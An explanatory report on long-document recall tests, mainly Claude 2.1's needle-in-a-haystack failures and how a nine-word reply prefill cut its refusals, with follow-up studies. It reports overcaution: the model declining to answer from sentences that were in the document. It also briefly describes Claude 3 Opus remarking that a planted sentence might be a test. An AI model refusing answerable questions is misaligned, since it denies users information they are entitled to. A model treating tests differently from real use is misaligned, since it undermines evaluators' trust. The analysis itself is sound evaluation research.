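Claude 2.1 often failed to find one sentence in a long document and report what it said, a much simpler task than an arithmetic word problem. An outside tester discovered this on the day of the model's release, just after Anthropic had advertised it as a model for long documents. Fifteen days later, Anthropic reported that supplying the first nine words of the model's reply nearly eliminated the failures.

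### What Anthropic claimed at launch

With Claude 2.1, Anthropic doubled the amount of text a customer could submit from 100,000 tokens to 200,000, which it called an industry first. According to the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, Anthropic had already trained the previous model, Claude 2, to take in 200,000 tokens but had let customers use only half of that.

A model can take in 500 pages and still fail to use a sentence on page 240, so Anthropic also made a claim about recall. It admitted in the appendix that long inputs had been unreliable in its first version, and that models sometimes missed information partway through a text. It wrote that the update improved Claude's ability to use the full window without making mistakes, and included a chart of recall at different document lengths.

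Anthropic also reported that Claude 2.1 was more careful with documents than Claude 2.0. It gave 30% fewer incorrect answers and was a third to a quarter as likely to conclude wrongly that a document supported a claim. Anthropic described these tests as early-stage. This caution might well make the model hesitate to answer a question from one stray sentence, which the first outside test required it to do.

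### Kamradt's test

Greg Kamradt, an entrepreneur who builds AI applications, had created a needle-in-a-haystack test earlier that month and tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic gave him early access to Claude 2.1 and credits to repeat the test on it. *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) dates the second run to 21 November, the day Claude 2.1 was released.

The haystack consisted of essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mostly about startups, joined until they reached the required length. The needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a forum post by people who reused Kamradt's code, explains that the model had to answer the question "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" using only the text provided.

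The needle is about the "best" thing to do, while the question asks about the "most fun" one. This mismatch is among the complaints in flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*, a hostile but useful blog post that quotes Anthropic's account at some length. Most people would treat the two as the same in conversation, but a model that has learned to check whether a document supports an answer might not.

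Kamradt varied the length of the document and the depth of the needle, meaning how far into the document he placed it. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, list 35 lengths from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and 35 depths from top to bottom, which makes 1,225 combinations. GPT-4 graded the replies.

The lengths are evenly spaced, about 6,000 tokens apart, but the depths cluster near both ends. Twenty of the 35 depths fall in the first or last tenth of the document, and only seven fall in the middle half. A plain average over the grid therefore gives the beginning and end far more weight than the middle, so it is not the chance that the model will find a fact placed at random.

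All 1,225 combinations in Kamradt's test also use the same needle and the same question, so odd wording in the question could affect every request. The 600 arithmetic problems that Kojima and colleagues used in 2022 differed from one another, so one oddly worded problem could affect only one six-hundredth of a model's score. Kamradt's test is therefore good for showing how length and position matter for one question, but a poor basis for a general recall score.

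### Where Claude 2.1 missed the needle

Claude 2.1 almost always found the needle at the very top or very bottom of the document, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*. When the needle was elsewhere, the model began to miss it in documents of about 24,000 tokens and missed it much more often above about 90,000.

Accounts of the test differ on which end of the document had worse recall, probably because there were two patterns. Bito's *Claude 2.1 (200K Context Window) Benchmarks* explains that the model generally did worse when the needle was near the top than near the bottom. But above 90,000 tokens, recall in the lower part of the document also deteriorated. The very top was a narrow exception. The next depth on Kamradt's grid, 0.89%, is already nearly 1,800 tokens into a 200,000-token document.

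Kamradt's two runs were set up differently:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of run | 8 November 2023 | 21 November 2023 |
| Longest document | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Lengths × depths | 15 × 15 | 35 × 35 |
| Where recall declined | Above about 73,000 tokens | From about 24,000 tokens, sharply above about 90,000 |
| Weakest positions | 10% to 50% of the way in | Most of the document apart from the very top and bottom |

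The Decoder concluded that GPT-4 Turbo did better, though it was also tested on less text. The 73,000 and 90,000 token figures are not directly comparable, because the two companies' models divide text into tokens differently. Durner's *Claude 2.1* reports that Anthropic's tokenizer produced about 12% more tokens than OpenAI's for the English version of a European Union regulation. If that holds for Graham's essays, and if Kamradt counted each model's own tokens, 90,000 Claude tokens are about as much text as 80,000 GPT-4 tokens. The sharp declines would then have begun at fairly similar lengths, and the clearer difference is that Claude 2.1 had already been missing needles in much shorter documents.

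GPT-4 Turbo's result also depended on the needle. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) describes tests that gave the model the same instruction with three different needles: the San Francisco sentence, one about a place called Thornfield Hollow, and one about something called PistachioAI. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the San Francisco sentence, which the paper attributes to a conflict with what the model had learned in training. Its training data presumably included many other suggestions for what to do in San Francisco, and nothing about Thornfield Hollow.

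Bito's summary of Kamradt's results warns that a different prompt, question or background text could change the outcome for Claude 2.1, and it recommends comparing prompts. But this was expensive, because one pass through the grid feeds the model about 123 million tokens. The Claude 2.1 run cost around $1,000, so trying the 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues compared on arithmetic would have cost about $16,000.

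### The edit

On 6 December, Anthropic published a response called "Long context prompting for Claude 2.1". It had rerun the test and found that when Claude 2.1 failed, the model often replied with some version of "Unfortunately the essay does not provide a definitive answer". According to AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, Anthropic attributed this to training meant to stop the model from answering without enough support in the document.

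Anthropic then left the essays, the needle and the question alone and supplied the opening words of the reply. In the notation used earlier for the arithmetic prompts, the edit looks like this:

```
Original:   M( essays with needle + question + start-of-reply label )

Edited:     M( essays with needle + question + start-of-reply label
               + "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" )
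```

Nothing followed the label in the original prompt, so the model generated its whole reply, whereas in the edited prompt it had to continue from the colon at the end of the added sentence.

Anthropic reported that adding this sentence was enough to raise the score from 27% to 98%. Willison and the passage that flyingpenguin quotes give the same wording, which is the better one to use for repeating the edit. The Decoder's version begins with "This is" and leaves out a "the". The difference may not matter, but small changes in wording had large effects on arithmetic scores.

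### What the two percentages measure

Anthropic describes the figures as scores on "the original evaluation". It doesn't specify in that passage which lengths and depths the percentages average over, or whether the 27% came from Kamradt's run or from Anthropic's repeat of it.

*The Needle In a Haystack Test* (Dhinakaran and Jolley, 2024) treats the 27% as Kamradt's overall score. His slides give no overall score for Claude 2.1, but the grid allows a rough check. Sixteen of the 35 lengths are below 90,000 tokens. If the overall score was 27%, the model averaged at most 59% on those shorter documents, even if it scored zero on all the longer ones. That is lower than reports of a sharp drop at 90,000 tokens would suggest. It is possible, since the misses began at 24,000 tokens, but it makes the attribution to Kamradt less certain.

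Dhinakaran and Jolley also attribute the rise to two changes, the added sentence and a new needle that suited the essays better. But Anthropic says it got the better result "on the same evaluation" by adding the sentence, and it describes the more suitable needle as a separate experiment. Anthropic ran the tests, so its account is more trustworthy.

The percentages may not be simple counts of needles found. Kamradt's slide for GPT-4 Turbo shows scores such as 40%, 65% and 85% for some combinations of length and depth. He ran the longer documents twice, and two right-or-wrong marks can average only 0%, 50% or 100%, so the grading must have allowed partial credit. If Claude 2.1 was graded the same way, its 27% score could include some replies that were only partly right.

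The main result holds despite these uncertainties. If both figures cover all 1,225 combinations, the edit raised the total from the equivalent of about 331 correct replies to about 1,200. Even with only 100 requests per prompt, a 71-point gap would be more than ten times its standard error. It remains uncertain what to call the two numbers and how well the model would do on other documents and questions.

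Anthropic's later *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* gives Claude 2.1 an average recall of 94.5% on a needle-in-a-haystack test across all lengths, and 92.7% at 200,000 tokens. Someone who looked up Claude 2.1's score on "the needle-in-a-haystack test" could therefore find 27%, 94.5% or 98%, all published by Anthropic.

### How the opening words commit the model to a quotation

The first one or two tokens of a refusal largely determine the rest. With the original prompt, Claude 2.1 could begin its reply in many ways. "Unfortunately" leads towards a statement that the essay doesn't answer the question, while "The" or "According" could lead towards the recommendation about the park and the sandwich. Once the model has written "Unfortunately, the essay does not", it is very unlikely to end the sentence with a recommendation.

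The model can refuse most of the time even if its preference for refusing is slight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token has a 40% probability of being "Unfortunately" and a 35% probability of being "The", with other words sharing the rest. Under greedy decoding, the model would start with "Unfortunately" every time. A slight tilt toward refusing can therefore produce a very low score, and a small push the other way can remove it.

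The prefill has a much stronger effect. The model now starts writing after a colon that introduces a quotation, so the natural continuation is a sentence from the text. A refusal beginning with "Unfortunately" used to be one of the most likely openings, but it would no longer follow from the words before it. The model could still write one, because a prefill changes the probabilities without ruling anything out.

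The word "most" also makes the task easier. The original question requires the model to judge whether the document contains enough to support an answer, and it can respond that it doesn't. With the prefilled sentence, the model only has to pick the most relevant sentence, and there always is one, even if its relevance is weak. In a collection of essays about startups, few other sentences are as relevant as the one about things to do in San Francisco.

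The model still has to find that sentence. The prefill contains nothing about San Francisco, parks or sandwiches, so it works equally well as an opening for any question about any document. The model needs to get the start of the quotation right, because after "The best thing to do in San" the rest is mostly copying. A contributor to the forum thread *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting* describes the trick as getting the model to produce the first token of text from the document.

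Once the model has written the quotation, its reply contains the fact. A grader checking for Dolores Park will find it whether the model goes on to answer the question directly or adds that the essays don't really discuss the subject. Any further answer can also draw on the quotation. Similarly, "Let's think step by step" got a model to write down an intermediate result before it committed to an answer.

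Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (September 2023) had already recommended extracting relevant quotations before answering. In his test, Kamradt instead asked the model a plain question, as most users would.

The opening words have a drawback that Kamradt's test could not detect. Every document in the grid contained the needle, so always quoting something could only help the model. If a document has no answer, the same nine words still prompt the model to quote, and it may offer an irrelevant sentence or make one up. Another contributor to the forum thread warned that priming a reply in this way can lead to invented answers.

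### Trying the edit on other models

The obvious next experiment was to start GPT-4 Turbo's reply with the same sentence. The forum thread's first post called for tests on OpenAI's models, but a later reply pointed out that OpenAI's chat format didn't let a developer write the start of a reply for the model to continue. Kamradt's comparison of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo therefore can't be repeated with the sentence added to both models' replies. A tester could only ask GPT-4 Turbo to begin with the sentence, and it might not comply.

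Newer Claude models also reject a prefill. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 recommends putting instructions in the system prompt, which contains general directions and comes before the conversation.

Some software hides the error that would alert a tester to the problem. Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, now adds a user message whenever a conversation sent to one of these models would otherwise end with the model's own words, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). A tester who sent the 2023 prompt through Agno would get a normal reply and a normal-looking score. But the model would have received "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" as a finished message, followed by a new user message, so it could open its reply with "Unfortunately".

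## Did the sentence improve retrieval or remove refusals?

Claude 2.1 could have failed Kamradt's test by not finding the hidden sentence, or by finding it and declining to answer from it. Anthropic attributed the failures to the model declining to answer. If that is right, the original 27% score largely reflected the model's caution, and the nine added words raised the score by reducing that caution.

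### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 on long, realistic documents to reduce inaccurate answers. This included training it not to answer a question when the document doesn't contain enough to justify an answer. In a passage that AI Sidequest quotes, Anthropic says it believes "general or task-specific data" from this training made the model less likely to answer from an out-of-place sentence, though this is an informed guess.

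The Decoder describes an example in which Anthropic's researchers inserted a sentence into the middle of a legal text, declaring 21 November, the day Claude 2.1 came out, "National Needle Hunting Day". When a user asked about the holiday, the model refused to recognise it. It stopped refusing when the opening words were added. The refusal is a mistake for someone who only wants to know what the text contains, because the declaration is there. Someone who suspects that the text has been tampered with might prefer the refusal.

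Anthropic also tested sentences that belonged in the documents where they appeared. AI Sidequest reports that these did not cause the same problem, and Dhinakaran and Jolley report that scores rose significantly when the needle was a small detail from the original essay. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the model still had to find one sentence in a long text.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the rest of an essay may give extra clues to a detail that its author put there, and Claude 2.1 may have seen Graham's essays in training. The Decoder also reports that the opening words improved answers from sentences that did fit. If the only problem had been that the needle was out of place, those answers should have had little room to improve. Either the model was reluctant to rely on single sentences of any kind, or the opening words also helped it look for them.

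### Evidence from the model card

The appendix to the Claude 2 model card supports the claim that Claude 2.1 was more cautious. Anthropic asked it 150 difficult factual questions and counted wrong answers, such as naming the wrong city as Bolivia's fifth most populous, separately from admissions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure." Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely than Claude 2.0 to decline instead of giving a wrong answer.

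Those questions tested the model's memory, without a document to consult. Kamradt's test is closer to the finding that Claude 2.1 was a third to a quarter as likely to wrongly conclude that a document supported a claim. But Anthropic's text doesn't give the rate at which the model rejected claims that a document did support. A model that rejected every claim would never make the error Anthropic counted, but it would fail Kamradt's test completely.

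### Why caution alone is not enough

Reluctance to answer from out-of-place sentences doesn't easily explain where Claude 2.1 failed. The sentence about Dolores Park is out of place anywhere in a collection of startup essays, so a model that simply refused to answer from odd sentences would have refused wherever it appeared. But Claude 2.1 almost always reported the sentence when it was at the very top or bottom of the document, and did much worse when it was elsewhere in a long document.

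A combination of caution and weak retrieval fits better. Suppose the model retrieves a sentence strongly when it is near either end of the document and more weakly when it is in the middle, and answers only if retrieval is strong enough. Training that raises this threshold would then make the model refuse in the weak cases while still answering in the strong ones. The opening words could help by lowering the threshold, strengthening retrieval, or both.

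The wording of the refusals doesn't show whether the model found the sandwich sentence. A model could sensibly write "Unfortunately the essay does not provide a definitive answer" either after finding the sentence and judging it inadequate or after missing it. A refusal that mentioned the park would have been much more informative.

A tester could distinguish failed retrieval from refusal by grading the evidence separately from the answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a needle test in which models must answer the question and cite the needle that supports the answer. If Claude 2.1 had cited the right sentence and still declined to answer, that would be good evidence of reluctance.

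### A repeat with random numbers

Arize, a company that makes software for evaluating AI systems, repeated the test with prompting guidance from Anthropic, and Claude 2.1's misses fell from 165 to 74. Dhinakaran, one of Arize's founders, and Jolley later explained that they hid a random number, which changed on every request, and had a program search the reply for it. A model could therefore hedge at length and still get credit if its reply included the number.

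They could not reproduce Anthropic's 98%. How far short they fell is hard to tell, because they don't give the number of requests. It makes a big difference:

| Assumed grid | Requests | Score without the sentence | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 lengths × 15 depths | 225 | 26.7% | 67.1% |
| 35 lengths × 35 depths | 1,225 | 86.5% | 94.0% |

Kamradt used the smaller grid for GPT-4 Turbo and the larger one for Claude 2.1. The smaller one looks more likely here, because Dhinakaran and Jolley say their results without the sentence were close to Kamradt's, whose overall score they give as 27%. If so, adding the sentence produced a large gain but still left about a third of the numbers unreported, which is far from nearly solving the problem.

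The 74 remaining misses would be especially useful to read, but Dhinakaran and Jolley report only the totals. The replies would show whether Claude 2.1 had failed to find the number and quoted some other sentence, or had still been cautious and declined despite the opening words.

### A repeat with thirty needles

Anthropic ran a broader version for its next generation of models, described in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Each prompt used one of 30 pairs of needle and question, chosen at random. Half of the documents came from Graham's essays and half from a mixture of Wikipedia, legal, financial and medical texts. For every combination of length and position, Anthropic made 20 versions with different background text.

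Every prompt ended with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:", which differs from the 2023 sentence by one word. These are the average recall scores, in per cent:

| Model | All lengths | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9 | 91.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4 | 91.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 94.5 | 92.7 |

The result for Claude 2.1 shows that the added sentence worked for more than the planted fact about sandwiches in San Francisco. It also shows that the model could usually find and copy a planted fact from 500 pages. At the longest length, the model scored slightly higher than two of the newer models.

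Anthropic wrote that the sentence added to Claude 3's prompt "improves recall by reducing refusals", but it gave no scores without the sentence and no count of refusals. The scores it did give are compatible with the claim but don't test it. Opus might have scored just as well without the added sentence.

Other testers adopted the same approach. *RULER*, a later collection of long-document tests, includes a task that hides a "magic number" in Graham's essays. *CriticalKV* (2025), a paper about reducing the memory that language models use, ends its prompts partway through a sentence, just before the number, with the stated purpose of preventing refusals. This is reasonable for comparing ways of saving memory, since refusals would interfere with the comparison. But the resulting scores don't show how often the model would answer a user's plain question.

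### What the sentence might cost

flyingpenguin objects that the added sentence changed the goal. By its analogy, Anthropic was selling a football robot and counting any "relevant" kick as a goal. This is a bit unfair to the 98% figure. In Kamradt's documents the most relevant sentence did contain the answer, so a model that quoted it had scored a real goal.

The objection is much stronger for documents with no answer in them, where the model may present an irrelevant quotation as one. Testing for this requires some documents without the needle, and two rates:

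```
H  = share of documents WITH the fact where the model reports it
F  = share of documents WITHOUT the fact where it answers anyway

d' = z(H) - z(F)
```

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(98%) is 2.05 and z(27%) is -0.61. The difference z(H) − z(F), called d' (pronounced "d-prime"), measures sensitivity, or how well the model distinguishes documents that contain the answer from those that don't.

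The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each document gives the model some amount of evidence that the answer is present, and that the model answers when this evidence passes a threshold. A prompt that only lowers the threshold raises both H and F and leaves d' unchanged, while a prompt that improves the search makes the two kinds of document easier to tell apart and raises d'.

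The two published scores give H before and after the edit. The false-alarm rates below are invented:

| Prompt | H | F (invented) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 0.1% | 2.48 |
| With the sentence, if F rises a lot | 98% | 33.6% | 2.48 |
| With the sentence, if F rises a little | 98% | 5% | 3.70 |
| With the sentence, if F doesn't change | 98% | 0.1% | 5.14 |

If F rose from 0.1% to about 34%, sensitivity would be unchanged. The model would find the fact in 71 more of every 100 documents that contained it, and give a false answer for about 34 more of every 100 that didn't. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often users ask about facts that aren't in the document.

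For d' to stay the same, z(F) has to rise by 2.67, as much as z(H) did. F would then have to reach about 63% if it started at 1%, or about 85% if it started at 5%. An experiment would easily detect rates that high. Testing a hundred documents without the needle, averaging 100,000 tokens each, would have cost about $80 at the price Kamradt paid.

The tester would need to define a false alarm carefully. Suppose the document has no needle, and the model completes the opening words with a sentence about San Francisco's startups, then adds that the essays don't recommend anything fun to do there. The model has quoted something irrelevant, as instructed, but hasn't misled anyone. A program that counted every quotation as an answer would make the added sentence look far worse than it is.

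The calculation also assumes that the evidence from both kinds of document follows bell curves of equal width. This is crude, because Claude 2.1 found needles near the ends of a document much more easily than those in between, but it is good enough to show why the question can't be answered from H alone.

### Has anyone measured false alarms?

No published test appears to give F for Claude 2.1 with and without the sentence. Kamradt put the needle in every document. Anthropic reported only recall for its 30 needles. Dhinakaran and Jolley say they separately tested how well the system recognises when it can't retrieve the data, but they don't give the result.

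*Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* (2024) describes an image test of other models that includes cases where none of the targets is present. With five absent targets to look for, GPT-4o had the best score in two of the settings, but it correctly identified them as absent only 25% of the time in one and 37% in the other. A test that used only images containing targets would have missed this weakness.

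The closest comparison for text is *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026). They planted invented facts in condensed versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asked four models 30 questions about each text. Some questions were about the planted facts, and some were about things that weren't in the text.

They asked the questions with two prompts. In the standard prompt, they told the model to infer the most logical answer if the text didn't state one. The stricter prompt added an instruction to otherwise answer "Not mentioned in the text or story", and ended "Don't make it up." This addition makes declining easier, which is roughly the opposite of what Anthropic's edit does.

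The table gives results at each model's maximum length. H is the score for facts stated in the text, and F is 100% minus the score for recognising when a fact is absent. This report adds the calculation of d'.

| Model | H, standard | F, standard | d' | H, strict | F, strict | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% | 27% | 1.84 | 72% | 10% | 1.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 22% | 1.24 | 67% | 23% | 1.18 |
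| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 16% | 3.32 | 97% | 13.1% | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 14% | 3.41 | 97% | 14% | 2.96 |

The stricter prompt cut ChatGPT-5-mini's correct answers (H) and false answers (F) by 17 points each, while its sensitivity hardly changed. The prompt mostly made the model decline more often. The drop in H alone would have looked like damaged retrieval, and the drop in F alone like better reliability.

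The other three models changed very little. Each percentage seems to come from about 100 answers, so the drops in d' for DeepSeek and Gemini, caused by two extra misses each, could easily be due to chance. Even for ChatGPT-5-mini, where the match is nearly perfect, the true d' could have changed by a few tenths.

A smaller experiment with the same model is even more suggestive. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through the text, mostly around the middle. ChatGPT-5-mini reported six of them with the standard prompt and none with the stricter one. The stricter prompt also raised its score on absent facts from 80% to 100%. The text and the facts were the same, so the model could evidently find those six even when it didn't report them. This evidence is anecdotal because each prompt was tested on only one set of questions, but it matches what Anthropic claimed had happened with Claude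 2.1.

When the facts were packed even more tightly around the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini found none of them and scored 100% on absent facts with either prompt. A model that declined every question would get the same scores. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "Faithfulness Masking", and warn against interpreting the score for absent facts without the score for present facts.

These results make Anthropic's explanation more believable, since they show that discouraging unsupported answers can suppress correct ones. They don't show how much of the gain from 27% to 98% came from removing refusals. Removing refusals probably accounted for most of it, given the wording of Claude 2.1's replies and its better results on sentences that fitted the surrounding text. But if refusals were the whole problem, the needle's position should not have mattered so much.

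### What planted sentences leave out

Claude 3 Opus sometimes wrote that it might be undergoing a test. One needle was a sentence naming figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the best pizza toppings. Opus quoted it after the added opening words, then wrote that it was unrelated to the surrounding essays on programming languages and startups. It also wrote that someone might have inserted the sentence as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention".

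The reply counts as a hit because it contains the right fact, but it also expresses the kind of doubt that may have made Claude 2.1 decline. Quoting first let the model include both. Anthropic acknowledged that using such a contrived task could become a limitation as models improve. A model that recognises a planted sentence may treat it differently from one that belongs in a user's document.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that an out-of-place needle can also make the search easier, and calls the task a poor proxy for real ones. Such a needle made the task harder for Claude 2.1, so the effect needs to be tested.

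Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a company that makes search software for AI applications, did this with 18 models. Its researchers wrote needles about writing advice, which suited Graham's essays, and needles about search technology, which suited a collection of research papers. In Graham's essays, models did significantly better with the needles that didn't belong. In the research papers, whether the needle belonged made almost no difference. Chroma didn't draw a general rule because it had tested only two subjects.

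The same researchers added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice "from my college classmate", and a distractor gave the best tip from a college professor. Even one distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer when uncertain, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. An instruction to quote the most relevant sentence might do more harm here than in Kamradt's test, because the model has several plausible sentences to choose from.

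Kamradt's needle and question also shared many words, including "thing to do in San Francisco", so a model could find the needle largely by matching text. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki to identify the sentence as relevant.

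At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Asking for a chain of thought did not solve the problem. Chroma points out that 72.4% of the pairs in *NoLiMa* need outside knowledge of this kind, so the test combines two difficulties. Chroma's researchers also used needles that needed no such knowledge and varied how similar they were to the question. Scores still fell more for the less similar pairs as the text grew longer.

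Claude 2.1's 98% is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles questions worded differently from the document. The added sentence does not help the model work out that Kiasma is relevant to Helsinki, and the model has to give the quotation immediately, before it has written down any connection between them.

### The end of the prefill

Anthropic dropped support for prefills from Claude 4.6 onward, saying that models were now intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most uses no longer needed them. Its guide lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as one of the old uses and says that Claude is now "much better at appropriate refusals". A clear request in the user's message should be enough.

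That may well be true, but the guide includes no measurements of it. A tester can check by asking a current model questions about documents that contain the answer and documents that don't, with and without a request to quote the most relevant sentence.

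## Do question position and quoting first improve recall from long documents?

Two months before Claude 2.1 came out, Anthropic found that asking a model to quote relevant passages before answering consistently improved its recall from long documents, though probably not by much on the stronger of the two models tested. Other researchers have found larger effects from the position of the question. Models that answer without reasoning first do much better when the question comes after the document than when it comes only before it, though most of the evidence is from short passages.

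### How Anthropic built its test

Anthropic wanted questions that Claude could not answer from memory, so it used a public government document dated 13 July 2023, after Claude's training data ended. *实验性测试 Claude 的长上下文问答能力*, a Chinese translation of the code notebook that Anthropic released with the study, identifies the document as that day's issue of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices.

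Anthropic kept 88 sections of the document, each between 200 and 5,000 tokens long. It used two as examples of how to write good questions, then had Claude write five multiple-choice questions about each of the other 86, or 430 in all. Claude tended to make the right answer more detailed than the wrong ones, so Anthropic asked for detailed wrong answers in the prompt. Claude also often asked about "this document" or "this notice", which is unclear in a text that contains a dozen notices, so Anthropic told it to identify the source explicitly.

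Anthropic then ran two controls on Claude Instant 1.2, a smaller and faster model than Claude 2. Given only the section that a question came from, the model answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Anthropic discarded the rest as too hard, although on some of them Claude's original "correct" answer was the one at fault. Given only an unrelated section, the model scored 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. General knowledge and clues in the wording of the options probably account for the extra nine points. (The translated notebook has 36% for this control, perhaps from a different run.)

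For each remaining question, Anthropic combined the source section with other randomly chosen sections to make a long document. Claude Instant had answered all these questions correctly from the source section alone, so if it now got one wrong, the added text was the likely cause.

The post gives the lengths of these documents as 75,000 and 90,000 tokens in one place, and as 70,000 and 95,000 in several others. The code sets limits of 70,000 and 95,000 and leaves out the section that would cross the limit, so documents could be up to 5,000 tokens shorter. That might explain the 90,000 figure, but not the 75,000, which is above the 70,000 limit.

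### Four prompts, with and without quotations

Anthropic compared four prompting strategies:

| Strategy | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Base | None |
| General examples | Two general-knowledge questions, such as the boiling point of water |
| Two document examples | Two questions about other sections of the same document |
| Five document examples | Five questions about other sections of the same document |

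Each of the four strategies also had a version with a scratchpad, where the model had to copy two or three relevant quotations before choosing an answer. Anthropic put the source section at the beginning, middle or end of the document and used two document lengths. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations, or about 18,600 requests if each combination covered all 387 questions that the notebook kept.

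Quoting first helped in every head-to-head comparison. Examples about the same document also helped, and five helped more than two, but general-knowledge examples made no apparent difference. Both kinds showed the model the question format equally well, so the format alone doesn't explain why the same-document examples helped.

For Claude Instant, Anthropic's written account gives only the direction of these results. It does give scores for Claude 2, which rose from 0.939 with the base prompt to 0.961 with the strategy that had worked best on Claude Instant, five document examples plus quotations. Anthropic describes this as 36% fewer errors:

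```
Errors with the base prompt:   1 - 0.939  =  0.061
Errors with the best prompt:   1 - 0.961  =  0.039

Reduction:   (0.061 - 0.039) / 0.061  =  0.36
```

The calculation is right, and it fairly describes an improvement near the top of the scale, where few errors remain. But the number of errors is small. If each score comes from one pass over 387 questions, Claude 2 went from about 24 mistakes to 15, a difference of 1.4 standard errors. If each score is an average over the three positions, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, although asking the same question three times gives less information than asking three different ones.

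The base prompt was also at a disadvantage. In the translated notebook, it supplies the opening words of the reply, "Based on the government record provided, the correct answer to the question is:", so the model has to answer at once. The scratchpad version leaves the reply blank. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of quoting and of removing a direct-answer cue, much like the one in the 2022 arithmetic experiments. Quoting also helped in the prompts with examples, which had no such opening words, so the cue can't explain the whole pattern. But Claude 2's improvement came from combining quotations, five examples and a blank reply, so there is no way to tell how much of the 36% came from quoting.

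The Claude 2.1 prefill was also an instruction to quote first, but it was placed in the reply instead of the request. With either placement, the model can base its answer on a few copied lines instead of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Where in the document the answer was

Claude Instant did worse the further the source section was from the question at the end of the prompt. Claude 2 did slightly worse when the source section was in the middle of the longer documents. Quotations and examples substantially improved answers when that section was at the beginning or middle, but could make them worse when it was at the very end.

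Anthropic suggests that the examples caused the drop by putting more text between the document's last section and the question. This explanation would fit the results for quoting, which helped in every comparison. Anthropic wasn't very worried about the drop, since only a small part of any document is at the very end.

The position results may have another flaw. The notebook's code for putting the source section at the beginning includes it twice in a row. This happens with every prompt, so it doesn't favour one over another, but it makes the beginning different from the other two positions. A second copy seems more likely to help than to hurt, so if Anthropic ran the code as printed, Claude Instant may have been even weaker at the beginning than its scores suggest.

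In contrast, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had found that models usually did best when the answer was near either end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. Anthropic suggested that length might explain the difference, because the inputs in *Lost in the Middle* averaged about 15,000 tokens. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that the dip in the middle is most prominent in shorter inputs, while in longer ones accuracy declines when the relevant information comes earlier. The results followed this pattern in one of its tests, which used 100 factual questions with the relevant Wikipedia page in three positions and at five lengths.

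### Why the order matters

Anthropic's study always put the question after the document, so it can't show whether that is the best place for it. There is a reason to think the order matters, because most language models process text from left to right. For each token, the model computes a set of numbers that represents the token in its context, using only that token and the ones before it:

```
h_t = f(x_1, x_2, ..., x_t)
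```

Here x_1 to x_t are the tokens up to position t, and h_t is the representation of the last of them. If the document comes first, the model has to represent all of it without knowing the question. If the question comes first, the model represents the question without having seen the document:

```
[document] [question]               the question can draw on the document
[question] [document]               the document can draw on the question
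[question] [document] [question]    the document can draw on the question,
                                    and the second question on everything
```

In every case, the model can draw on the whole prompt as it writes the reply, but only through representations it has already computed and can't change.

The evidence firmly favors putting the question after the document. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 49.9% with the document first and 36.4% with the question first, on reading-comprehension tests of older models such as GPT-J and Llama 2. GPT-J gained the most from having the document first, rising from 33.3% to 64.5% on one set of questions. In two cases, the document-first order did slightly worse.

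Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found a similar gap on 21 newer open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice reading tests and put the passage either before or after the question and its options. They also tried changes that should widen or narrow the gap if left-to-right processing causes it. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
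|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3 |
| The same, but with the options blocked from drawing on the passage | 42.5 |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5 |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8 |

When the passage came last, the models scored about the same as they did with no passage at all. They could repeat the options slightly more accurately in this order than in the other, so they had not forgotten them. Five worked examples in the same format raised the score by only about three points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain much either. Flan-T5 models, which can process the whole prompt in both directions before answering, had a gap of only 2.3 points between the two orders.

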